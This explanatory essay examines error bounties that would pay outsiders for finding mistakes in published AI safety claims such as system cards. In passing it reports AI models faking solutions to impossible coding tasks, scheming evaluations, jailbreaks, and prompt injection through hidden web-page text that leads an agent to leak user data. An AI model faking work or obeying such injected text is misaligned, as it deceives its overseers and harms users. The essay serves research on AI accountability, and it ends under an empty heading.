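# Paying outsiders to find errors in published AI safety claims

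## Published safety claims and how a bounty works

An error bounty is an offer to pay outsiders who show that a published statement, calculation or test answer is wrong. The idea comes from the bug bounty, which technology companies have used since the 1990s to pay outsiders who report security faults in software. Artificial intelligence (AI) developers publish long documents about how safe or dangerous their systems are, and regulators, customers and other researchers use these documents when deciding what to allow, buy or study. Few of these readers can check them, and an error bounty would give outsiders a reason to do so.

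A safety claim is a published statement about what an AI system can do, will do or is protected against, offered as evidence about its risk. OpenAI made one when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, writing that the model was "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than its predecessor. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. OpenAI based this claim on offline tests and on jailbreak testing by its own staff and by outsiders. Anyone checking the claim would need to know which prompts the testers used, how many they used, and how they graded the replies.

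### The documents

Safety claims mostly appear in model cards, evaluation reports and research papers. A model card is a document that a developer publishes with a model, stating its intended use, test results and known limits. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), when reports of failures in machine-learning systems were increasing and people had no way to learn a trained model's effects before using it. Their template has nine headings, which cover model details, intended use, test data, results and caveats, among other topics. According to *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024), the card is intended for developers, regulators and businesses that build on a model, and may be less useful to the people affected by the model's output. It was meant to be one or two pages long, according to *A framework for fostering transparency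 in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021). Large AI companies now publish longer versions, which they call system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is more than 300 pages long.

An evaluation report is a published account of tests that a developer or an outside body ran on a model. Developers often summarise outside reports in their own cards as a second opinion. A safety paper is a research article about a method for making models safer or a way models misbehave. Company staff, academics and people at non-profit institutes write these papers. Other researchers build on them, and developers cite them as reasons to trust a technique.

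Most of this material gets little outside checking before it appears. A developer publishes its own card when it chooses, without review by an editor or referee. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the company began releasing the model that day. Outside testers may have had the model earlier, but testing a model is different from checking what its developer wrote about it. Papers sometimes go through peer review, in which a journal or conference asks a few specialists to read the manuscript. Those reviewers seldom rerun the experiments, and many authors post their work online before reviewers see it.

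Checking afterwards is also hard. Academics and journalists who investigate AI harms have limited access to the systems and often poor relations with the developers, according to *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021). Published results may also lack essential details. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) had difficulty assembling consistent test details for three popular models because developers reported scores without the metric or without the wording of the prompts, which can change a score considerably. The available details are scattered across papers, appendices, code repositories and blog posts.

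### How a software bounty runs

Histories of the bug bounty usually start with Netscape, whose web browser dominated the mid-1990s. Bugs in the browser had made newspaper front pages in 1995 and shaken public confidence, according to the book chapter *Implementation Flaws*. That October, Netscape offered $1,000 to the first person to report any severe security bug in the test version of its next browser, and merchandise for less serious bugs, according to Newsbytes' *Netscape Offers Rewards To "Bug Catchers"* (1995). The rules survive because a sceptic quoted them at length in a satirical mailing-list post, *Bugs Bounty* (1995). The bug had to be new, Netscape had to be able to reproduce it, Netscape decided what counted as severe, and the judges' decision was final. The Mozilla Foundation, which took over the browser's code, also left the final decision to its own staff when it offered $500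 a bug, according to Mozilla's *Program harnesses power of the open source community* (2004).

Today, the operator of a bounty programme (the body that runs it, sets its rules and pays) begins by publishing a scope, which states which products people may test, how they may test them, and which faults earn money. The operator usually adds a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith. In its *Rules of Engagement*, for instance, the code-hosting company GitHub waives certain copyright claims against participants and warns them that it cannot bind anyone else.

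The finder, an outsider who looks for errors, searches at their own expense and writes a report if they find one. In its *Post-Submission Guide*, HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for other organisations, asks for numbered steps that reproduce the fault, a working demonstration, and an account of what an attacker could do with it. An analyst then triages the report, checking that the fault is real, within scope and previously unknown. HackerOne gives two to four business days for this, though it calls its timings placeholders.

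The affected company then judges how serious the fault is and sets the payment. Under HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, it may pay nothing, and a finder who disagrees can ask for mediation. HackerOne's provisional timetable puts payment about two weeks after submission. The company's programmers write and test a fix before the question of disclosure arises. By default, a report on a resolved fault becomes public within 30 days of a disclosure request unless one side objects. Companies can choose stricter settings that require their consent or rule out disclosure.

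Bounties build on an older process for handling faults that involves no payment. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates such work, covers much the same steps as bounty rules and ends with deployment, when the people who run the software install the fix. Bounty rules tend to leave out that last phase.

### When the target is a statement

HackerOne defines a vulnerability as a software bug that lets an attacker violate a stated security policy. Most disputes are therefore short, because the analyst can follow the finder's steps and see whether the attack works.

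AI models fit the idea of a security vulnerability badly, as Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) explain in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, because they lack "distinct exploited and non-exploited states" and everyone expects them to make some mistakes. A spam filter's maker learns almost nothing from one message that slips through, and even thousands may not matter, but an easy, repeatable way of getting spam past the filter does. Cattell and colleagues therefore propose a second category, the flaw, which is behaviour that falls outside what the developer says the model is for, whether or not anyone attacks it. They would judge this against the model card, so the same behaviour can be a flaw in one model and acceptable in another. If a developer states little in the card, few behaviours can count as flaws. Cattell and colleagues judge the card for one model from Mistral, a French developer,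 too sparse for the purpose.

An error in a safety claim is a fault in the document rather than in the model. A model card that warns of occasional hate speech is accurate if the model sometimes produces it, while a card that misreports how the developer tested the model is wrong even if the model behaves well. One of the earliest internet bounties targeted a statement. Three weeks before Netscape's programme, Community ConneXion (1995), a small internet provider in Berkeley, offered a reward for security holes in software "advertised on the net as secure". Two researchers had just found a way to break the encryption in Netscape's browser in 25 seconds, and their prize was a T-shirt each. Netscape had no part in the offer. But a single working attack was enough to refute the word "secure", whereas most safety claims give a rate, a comparison or a summary of many tests, which one counterexample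 can't refute.

Published safety claims can be wrong in several ways, the simplest of which is a false statement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview attributed a quotation to the new model that had come from an older one, and the company removed it a day after publication. Anthropic also corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group that studies the possible welfare of AI systems.

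A claim may instead lack support. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added a caution that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The test results were the same, but the caution changed how much a reader could conclude from them. A claim can also be misleading even if every number in it is right, such as when a developer features its strong results and leaves out the weak ones, a habit Dhar and colleagues describe. Finally, a claim can go out of date. Within two days of publishing the Claude Fable 5 card, Anthropic changed one of the model's safeguards and had to rewrite the passages that described the old one.

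In all these cases, the company corrected its own document quickly and publicly. No one knows how many similar mistakes remain in cards of this length.

### One claim, step by step

Suppose a developer states in a model card that its model refuses 99% of requests for help with making illegal weapons. The developer's staff sent the model 2,000 such requests, and a scoring script counted 1,980 of the replies as refusals. (The case and its numbers are invented.)

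The operator copies this claim word for word into the bounty's scope, along with the model version, and offers money to anyone who shows that the figure is off by more than one percentage point. It also lets finders see the requests, the script and the saved replies, because the search would be mostly guesswork without them.

A finder reads the script, which searches each reply for signs of help, such as instructions or lists of parts, and records a refusal if it finds none. This means it scores empty replies as refusals, and the finder counts 140 of them among the saved replies. They are empty because the testing software cut off any reply that took longer than a minute and saved nothing. Helpful answers tend to be longer than refusals, so the time limit mostly discarded helpful answers, which are the failures the test was meant to catch.

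The finder sends those 140 requests to the same version of the model again, with no time limit. The model refuses 50 and answers 90. With the 1,840 real refusals from the first run, that makes 1,890 refusals out of 2,000, or 94.5%. The number of harmful requests the model answered rises from 20 to 110.

Reporting and triage work as they do for software. The report contains the claim, the faulty line of the script, the 140 empty files, the new replies and the sum. At triage, an analyst confirms that the claim is in scope, checks that nobody has reported the problem before, and repeats the count.

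The developer could object that an empty reply helped nobody, so scoring it as safe was fair. It could also propose dropping the empty replies, which leaves 1,840 refusals out of 1,860, or 98.9%, and this rounds to the published figure. The adjudicator, the person or panel that decides whether a report is right and how much it earns, has to choose between these readings. The second run supports the finder's case, provided that people who use the released model face no one-minute limit. Sampling chance can't explain the gap either, because with a true rate of 99% and 2,000 requests, it would usually move the result by less than half a point.

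The size of the reward depends on the error's severity tier, and all errors in a tier earn the same reward. If the developer had promised to release the model only with a refusal rate above 98%, the mistake undermines the release decision and belongs in the highest tier. It belongs in a lower tier if nothing depended on the refusal rate.

After the bounty is paid, the developer can correct the card in a minute, and should rerun every other test that it scored with the same script. Unlike a software fix, the correction doesn't change the product, so the model still answers the 110 requests. But readers now have a true figure to help them decide how far to trust the model. Disclosure is simpler than for a software fault, since no attacker profits from learning that a percentage was wrong, although the operator may want to withhold the 90 requests that worked. The counterpart of CERT/CC's deployment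 phase is harder, because somebody has to reach the people who have already quoted the 99% figure.

### Where the idea came from

The first proposals for paying outsiders to find faults in AI systems concerned bias. Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025), in *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, trace them to two articles from 2018. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) added safety in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report that grew out of a 2019 workshop and had several dozen contributors from AI companies, universities and policy institutes. They wrote about "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that people can test against evidence and argument. They found that people outside a developer had too little incentive to look for bias and safety problems in its systems, and no formal way to report them. They recommended that developers pilot "bias and safety bounties".

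Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that a bounty programme would still need pay rates for faults of different severity, a way to evaluate submissions, rules for timely disclosure, a channel for reports, a process for fixes, and protection against perverse incentives. They doubted that bounties alone could show a system to be safe, and thought the community of bounty hunters might be too small to give strong assurance. But they noted that a bounty could be worth paying even where no fix exists, because accurate documentation is itself valuable to users. In a footnote, they suggested that developers add to their model cards a public reward for finding problematic behaviour not described in the card. An error bounty instead pays people who find incorrect statements in the card.

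The experiments that followed mostly paid for examples of bad behaviour. Twitter ran the first bias bounty in 2021, on the program that cropped its users' pictures. Participants had one week, and five winners shared $7,000. Twitter gave participants the code and its published analysis of the program's bias, and asked for findings that went beyond that analysis. Checking whether the analysis was right would therefore not have earned a prize by itself. Kucenko and colleagues found only five such bounties up to 2024, none with a prize pool above $24,000.

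In 2022 OpenAI ran a broader contest for feedback on ChatGPT, described in Rethink Priorities' *AI Safety Bounties*. It drew 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes of $500 in credits. One researcher thought OpenAI's researchers had learned nothing of value from the entries, and mainly blamed how the company had set up the contest. Organisers first paid hackers to contradict a model card in 2024, the one for a model called OLMo. By then, a project named ERROR had begun paying people to look for mistakes in published scientific papers.

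## Which mistakes in a safety document could earn a payment

An outsider can find some mistakes in a safety document just by reading it. Finding others requires access to the public model, the code and saved test runs behind a result, or the developer's unreleased models and training records. A bounty can only pay for mistakes that outsiders can demonstrate, so the mistakes it covers depend largely on what the developer lets them see.

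### Mistakes on the page

OpenAI's presentation of GPT-5 in August 2025 included a chart of how often the model behaved deceptively in coding tasks. GPT-5's bar was labelled 50.0% but was shorter than one labelled 47.4%, according to FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025). OpenAI later posted a new chart with a rate of 16.5% for GPT-5, which fitted the height of the original bar, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess*. The wrong label had made the model look about three times as deceptive as OpenAI had found. Anyone watching could prove that the bar didn't match its label, but only OpenAI knew which was right.

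Anthropic made a more consequential mistake in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It had given the models impossible coding tasks, for example ones with a planted bug, and counted how often they faked a solution. It then repeated the tasks with an added instruction to report such problems instead of faking a solution. Anthropic originally reported that Opus 4 still faked solutions 5% of the time with this instruction, but the correct figure was 19%. It published the correct figure in another document on 5 August and corrected the card on 2 September.

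Between those two dates, a reader could have caught the mistake by comparing the documents. Before August, only someone with the test results could have caught it. Anthropic then corrected the table but not the caption beneath it, which created a new mistake that any reader can find. In the September caption, Anthropic still wrote that the instruction had reduced cheating "by over 9×" for Opus 4, and that Opus 4 had done best on this test. In the corrected table, Opus 4's cheating fell from 51% to 19%, a factor of 2.7, and Sonnet 4 did better, at 7%. Anthropic had inferred from the old numbers that Opus 4 might be the easier model to steer, but the new numbers support the opposite conclusion.

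Other mistakes hardly matter. In February 2026, Anthropic changed one score in its card for Claude Opus 4.6 from 70.7% to 70.6%. On the same day it made a more important correction, which changed the models covered by a safety commitment. The commitment had applied to all future models more capable than Opus 4.5, and Anthropic added the word "frontier" to match the wording of its earlier card. Someone with both cards could have reported the difference.

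### How many such mistakes to expect

Nobody has counted the mistakes in system cards, but *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) counts them in AI research papers. The researchers built a checker from OpenAI's GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and a journal, TMLR. The checker flagged an average of 3.8 mistakes per NeurIPS paper in 2021 and 5.9 in 2025. The number also rose when the researchers gave the checker only the first ten pages of each paper, so appendices, which NeurIPS began requiring authors to include in the main file in 2024, don't fully explain the increase.

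One study of published AI papers counted only objective mistakes, which have a clear right or wrong answer, such as a wrong formula, a miscalculation or a claim that disagrees with the reported results. It left out spelling, writing style and doubts about experimental design. One GPT-5 model searched each paper, and a second rechecked every finding and discarded false alarms. The second model also marked a mistake as substantive if it could change some of the results or their interpretation, or confuse a typical reader in a way that wasn't obvious. Of the NeurIPS papers, 30.8% had at least one substantive mistake.

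The researchers then checked 316 flagged mistakes by hand. They confirmed 263 and judged 86 of those, about a third, to be substantive. That share is probably too high for papers in general, because they had picked 60 papers in which the checker had already flagged something substantive. The 86 varied widely in seriousness. An invalid step in one paper on optimal control undid three of the four main theoretical results, while another paper only overstated the size of a dataset a hundredfold. A typical minor mistake was a procedure that ran for 500 steps in the text but 1,000 in a table.

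These rates don't carry over directly to safety documents, because more than half of the flagged mistakes were in mathematics, and system cards contain little of it. But a card of several hundred pages could still contain many mismatched numbers. If a bounty paid the same for each one, most of the money would go to inconsequential slips. Paying only for substantive mistakes would help, but people would have to agree on which mistakes are substantive. The checker marked 76 of the confirmed mistakes as substantive and Bianchi and colleagues marked 86, but only 62 were on both lists. The researchers also disagreed among themselves.

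### Mistakes in the code

A document can be perfectly consistent and still wrong if the software behind its numbers has a fault. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had to fix one in its time horizons, which measure how long a task a model can complete by itself. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR tries each model on about 230 tasks and assumes that the chance of success *p* on a task of length *t* is

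*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log *h* − log *t*)))

where *h* is the time horizon and *β* sets how sharply success drops off as tasks get longer. The software was supposed to choose the *h* and *β* that best fitted the results. Until 3 March 2026 it also subtracted a penalty that grew with the square of *β*, which flattened every curve, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Few of the tasks are long enough to challenge the strongest models, so there was little data to hold the far end of their curves in place, and a flatter curve crossed the 50% line at a longer task. With the penalty gone, the time horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

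A finder could have caught this with METR's code and its record of which attempts had succeeded, without seeing the tasks, about 85% of which METR keeps private. To check whether METR graded each attempt correctly, a finder would need the tasks and the transcripts, which record what the model did. Even a correct script gives wrong scores if the test's answer key contains errors.

A choice can change the result without being a mistake. METR tried several other reasonable curves, and some lowered recent time horizons by up to 35%, which is more than the penalty had added. Dropping the public tasks cut the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to just over 7. Both changes are defensible alternatives to METR's method, whereas METR had no good reason for the penalty. Even the penalty's effect was small compared with METR's published margins of error, which are often a factor of two in each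 direction. An operator would need to decide in advance whether a mistake that falls well within the published margins earns a payment.

### Tests run too weakly

A developer can score a test correctly and still underestimate its model. Results depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best work, such as by using better prompts, more attempts or tools. Anthropic claimed to have shown that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, could not do software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. According to *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, the company substantially under-elicited the model on at least one of the tests it relied on, and probably on more. This is a critic's judgement, and no correction is known.

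A finder could check this claim with the public model. If the model reliably completed such tasks with better tools, the claim would be wrong. If the model failed, the finder would have learned little, because their own elicitation might have been poor too.

Claims about weapons are much harder to check from outside, because the public model is trained to refuse the relevant questions. For the Claude 4 models, Anthropic also tested versions without the safety training, and gave the people deciding on release the best scores that any version had achieved. Outsiders have only the public model. They can show that it gives dangerous help, but if it refuses, they can't measure how much help it could give without the safety training.

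Differences in elicitation can also give one model two very different scores that are both correct, so a gap between scores doesn't by itself justify a bounty payment. In early 2025 OpenAI reported that its o3-mini model had solved over 32% of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research group that created FrontierMath, tested o3-mini itself and got 11%. OpenAI had prompted the model to use a Python tool, and Epoch AI thought OpenAI might also have used a better internal setup, more computing power or a different selection of problems. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, later said the model had reasoned for far longer in OpenAI's run than the public version could.

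So the 11% result doesn't show that the 32% figure was wrong. It would disprove a claim that ordinary users could expect 32%, but OpenAI hadn't made that claim. To test the original figure, a finder would need to repeat OpenAI's run under the same conditions, and OpenAI hadn't described those conditions fully enough for even Epoch AI to do that.

A developer can easily state the conditions that a claim covers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update*, the company now measures capabilities at maximum reasoning effort, to find the upper limit, and safety at the lowest setting available to users, because most use happens there. A finder who wanted to dispute one of those safety scores would know which setting to use, and that a bad result at a higher setting falls outside the claim.

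### Conclusions that go beyond the evidence

Some safety documents contain accurate results that don't support the conclusion drawn from them. In June 2025, AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* made this criticism of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, chiefly over biological weapons and hacking. In assessing its o3 model, OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, and therefore below its threshold for high risk. OpenAI reported four biology tests. o3 did so well on one that OpenAI thought the test was nearly too easy to be useful, and it matched or beat human experts on the others. According to *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, OpenAI didn't explain how it got from these results to "on the cusp", or which results would have changed its mind. Without that explanation,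 a finder can object to OpenAI's reasoning but can't prove it wrong.

Anthropic gave its reasoning in more detail in a February 2026 risk report, which allowed METR to criticize it closely. Anthropic had argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 employees could have chosen it while believing that the chance was 40%, which is far from "very low".

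Anthropic also misreported the survey. Five employees had first given a higher answer, and the company contacted only those five to clarify what they meant. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to correct this when it published its reviews in May.

The miscount would be easy to judge in a bounty because it is a false statement about 16 answers, although METR learned of it only from private correspondence with Anthropic. The weak argument would be harder to judge. METR found the evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion, partly because of its own tests and partly because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating dangerous research. A bounty that pays according to how much a mistake changes the conclusion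 would pay nothing for METR's main criticism, even though that criticism removes the published reason for believing the claim.

Readers can find such gaps without special access. In *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside reader questions Anthropic's use of closely related models to grade one another, because the models may share blind spots.

The critique's only objection is that some verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, not that the model is unsafe. An adjudicator would have to decide how much confidence is too much, and two competent people could disagree.

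Séb Krier of Google DeepMind wrote that most papers on scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer, "interpret cherry-picked results", according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. That criticism covers a whole field, but to earn a payment, a finder would have to name a paper, quote a sentence from it and show which results the paper left out.

### Omissions and missing methods

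A document can have a serious omission but no false statements. *Responsible AI in Open Ecosystems* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2024) examined about 457,000 ready-to-use models on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. The developers had documented risks for only 2.2% of them. For nearly all the rest, a finder would have no statement about risk to refute.

Outside evaluators leave things out as well. According to *Audit Cards* (2025), most evaluation reports lack details such as the auditors' conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. Sometimes a developer fills a gap later. In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to its card for Claude Opus 4.5, saying that it had continued to avoid training on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

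A reporting standard makes omissions easier to prove, because anyone can compare a document with a list of required items. On EvalCards, the short form that Dhar and colleagues propose, the developer lists each test with the ability or risk tested, the name of the test, the metric, the score without worked examples in the prompt, and the score with any other style of prompting. When the researchers filled in a sample card for a version of OLMo, they entered a safety score of 80.6 but had to mark the metric as not available, so nobody reading the card can refute the score, because they can't tell what it counts.

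STREAM is a framework for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares recent model reports with STREAM and recommends more openness where developers still report little. Outsiders can rarely repeat these high-stakes tests, so they depend heavily on the written method.

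Neither kind of document would settle every dispute. An EvalCard has no set place for reasoning time, which was part of the o3-mini disagreement, so a developer would have to put it in a footnote. Dhar and colleagues also ask developers to report only the tests they have run, so that the form is quick to complete. A missing metric would be obvious, but a missing test would not, whether the developer never ran it or ran it and didn't mention it. A bounty also gives developers a reason to state less, unless its rules require them to describe their method.

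### Claims that only the developer can check

Some of the most important safety claims concern how a company trained its model, and outsiders have no way to test them. One example is Anthropic's statement about the chain of thought. Researchers read a model's reasoning for signs that it intends to misbehave, and this works less well if training has rewarded the model for reasoning that looks good. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had accidentally exposed the reasoning to the reward system in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the same technical error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

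Someone inside Anthropic could have caught this mistake with little work. Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, estimates that noticing the problem in the earlier models should have taken one person a few hours. It suggests reading 100 random samples of what the reward system received, or altering the reasoning in some episodes and checking whether the reward changed. An outsider could not have done this for any payment, because the samples never left Anthropic. Redwood adds that Anthropic put little weight on readable reasoning in its risk report, so the mistake did not overturn the report's main conclusion.

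Test conditions can be just as hidden. Six days after publishing its card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic changed "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" in its description of one test (a token is a word or part of a word). Readers had no reason to suspect the original wording. Anthropic acknowledged the problem for Mythos Preview, writing that its most direct evidence on one question about AI's contribution to research was also what it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were sensitive (quoted in *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*).

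Developers can let selected outsiders see such evidence in confidence. When reviewing Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the full text, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR judged whether each removal was justified and whether the removed text affected any of its disagreements with Anthropic. For an earlier report, METR interviewed an Anthropic employee to verify many of the company's claims, according to *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*.

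Confidential access still leaves the developer in control of much of the evidence. In the survey case, METR saw only summaries of the conversations with the five employees. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the review, though it didn't do so or remove anything. METR wants future agreements to let the company remove only sensitive details. A bounty that gave finders confidential access would need the same limit, or the developer could pay for a mistake and keep it secret.

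## What AI companies' bounties cover and leave out

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all pay outsiders who find flaws in their AI products, but none of them has published an offer to pay for finding mistakes in a system card. Their public programmes mainly reward reports of security flaws, such as a way into another user's account. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay for reports of some kinds of harmful model behaviour, or of ways past the safeguards against it, and they keep the best-paid part of this work private.

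### Security bounties

OpenAI opened its security bounty in April 2023. On its disclosure page, it invites reports of "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws" in its systems. The top reward was $20,000 until OpenAI raised it to $100,000, a change it announced in *Security on the path to AGI*. It raised its rates again in November 2026. A critical fault in a core product such as ChatGPT now earns up to $30,000 and an exceptional one up to $100,000, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. Bonuses for high-quality reports, for loyal finders and for testing new features can bring the top payout to $172,000.

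Anthropic runs its security bounty through HackerOne. Its May 2026 policy limits the bounty to Anthropic's infrastructure and code, and excludes reports about model outputs, including jailbreaks and made-up facts. Reporters must supply a working demonstration, and Anthropic pays only the first person to report a fault.

Google launched a separate bounty for its AI products in October 2025 (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier*). It pays up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses for quality and novelty, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. The $20,000 is for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Search or the Gemini apps. The same attack on a less prominent product earns up to $15,000, SecurityWeek reports. Across all its bounties, Google paid more than 700 researchers over $17 million in 2025, according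 to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. More than $400,000 of that went to participants in an invitation-only event in Tokyo, who filed over 70 reports on AI products.

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* pays between $100 and $30,000 for faults in Copilot, the company's AI assistant. The amount depends on the type of fault, its severity and the completeness of the report. A complete report of a critical code-injection fault, which lets an attacker run their own commands, earns $30,000, while an incomplete report of the same fault earns $3,000. Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines* allow anyone aged 14 or over to take part, except residents of countries under sanctions and people who have worked for Microsoft in the past six months. The company paid more than $17 million in one year across all its products, according to ITPro's *The Microsoft bug bounty program just got a big update*. Neither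 Microsoft's total nor Google's shows how much went to AI faults.

### Bounties for model behaviour

In March 2026, OpenAI launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that could cause harm without being security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). Much of it concerns agents, AI products that browse the web or take other actions for a user. An attacker might hide text in a web page that makes a user's agent leak the user's private data. The attack has to work at least half the time to qualify. OpenAI also pays for ways to make a model reveal the company's proprietary information or to get around account bans, so part of the program protects OpenAI's own business. Rewards go up to $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

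That programme excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI privately pays much more for a few of them. OpenAI (2026) announced in July that it would pay $50,000, twice the previous amount, for a universal jailbreak (one that works across many different requests) that defeats its test of biological safeguards. Applicants submit their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement.

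Anthropic has run similar private bounties. Anthropic says an early one offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes a later round, which raised the maximum to $25,000 and gave invited researchers access to unreleased filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That round ended in May 2025, and participants moved to a new one on Claude Opus 4. In its May 2026 security policy, Anthropic still lists an email address for reporting jailbreaks and other model problems but doesn't promise to pay for the reports.

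Google excludes jailbreaks and alignment problems from its AI bounty and asks people to report harmful content through the product itself, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Microsoft doesn't normally pay for reports of harmful content either, but accepts them under the heading "AI derived harm".

### Would any of them pay for a wrong number?

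In the first section's invented example, a finder showed that a model refused 94.5% of weapons requests, although its developer had published 99%. Suppose the finder submitted that report to each of these programmes.

| Programme | Rule that bears on the report | Source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Covers security faults in OpenAI's systems | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, safety | Considers unlisted flaws only if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy | OpenAI |
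| OpenAI, biology | Pays for universal jailbreaks, with smaller awards for partial success | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, security | May pay $100 for a report that leads it to describe a security risk in its documentation | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, model safety | Pays for universal jailbreaks | Anthropic |
| Google, AI products | Excludes jailbreaks and alignment problems | Infosecurity Magazine |
| Microsoft, Copilot | Excludes documentation, and faults that a change to documentation would fix | Microsoft |

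None of these rules offers money for showing that the published figure is wrong. Anthropic's $100 payment for an improvement to a document comes closest. It might apply if a card understated the risk of an attack on users' data. It probably wouldn't apply to an incorrect refusal rate, since Anthropic excludes the content of model replies from this bounty. The payment is also small for several days' work.

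Microsoft's exclusion is the clearest, since correcting a wrong number only requires changing a document. Under OpenAI's safety bounty, the finder could easily name a remedy but would struggle to show a direct path to harm, because an incorrect refusal rate hurts people only when someone relies on it. The finder might do better to report the 90 weapons requests that the model answered, without mentioning the card. OpenAI could then pay for the report of dangerous behaviour and retrain the model without correcting the 99% figure in the card.

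Unlike the hackers in the 2024 trial on OLMo, someone who finds an error in one of these four companies' cards would have to report it through a channel the company built for another purpose, write to the people who produced the card, or publish the finding.

### Other places to report

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI problems, run by companies, public bodies and AI incident databases. Only three allow anonymous reports. Anonymity matters to people who work in the industry or depend on a developer for access. Nine allow public disclosure, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's security bounties and Google's AI bounty.

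The forms range from 7 fields, for OpenAI's security bounty, to 53, for MITRE ATLAS, which collects incidents involving AI systems. Short forms encourage people to report, but longer ones give staff more of the information they need to check a report quickly. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its exact version and how the finder accessed it, but most forms ask only for the model's name. An error bounty would also need more than the name, because a safety claim usually applies to one version. The operator would also need the disputed sentence and the version of the document, since companies revise their cards.

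Many AI researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Others had found a flaw that affected several developers and had to fill in a different form for each. Longpre and colleagues built a common form with six required fields, which finders can send to several organisations at once. They define a flaw as conditions or behaviour that allow someone to violate a policy on an AI system's safety, security or other unwanted effects. The finder's 90 harmful answers fit that definition, but the mistake in the card doesn't, so even this form would cover only half of the report.

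### What safe harbour protects

Someone who only checks the arithmetic in a model card has little need of safe harbour. It matters much more to someone who sends a model hundreds of requests for weapons instructions, because the developer could close their account or sue them.

Microsoft promises not to sue participants who break its bounty rules by accident or in good faith, and not to report them to the police. It treats research within the rules as authorised under the main US law against hacking, and waives any claim under US copyright law for getting around technical protections on the products in scope. It also waives its ordinary site policies where they would forbid such research. But these promises don't bind other companies, which could still take legal action against a finder whose test touches their services.

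Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that follows its bounty policy, but it decides for itself whether a finder acted in good faith. The invented finder may not be protected, because Anthropic presumes good faith in people whose sole purpose is to find a possible vulnerability and report it to the company, and this finder wanted to check a percentage. The promise also covers only legal action, and Anthropic is probably more likely to respond to a stream of weapons requests by closing the account.

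All these companies refuse to deal with finders who make threats. OpenAI denies safe harbour to anyone who uses extortion or similar pressure, as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported when the security bounty opened. Microsoft also withdraws the bounty from a finder who sets a deadline for the fix. Researchers and journalists often tell an organisation when they plan to publish a correction, so that it has time to respond, but a finder who told Microsoft to correct a document within two weeks could lose the reward.

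### What confidentiality does to a correction

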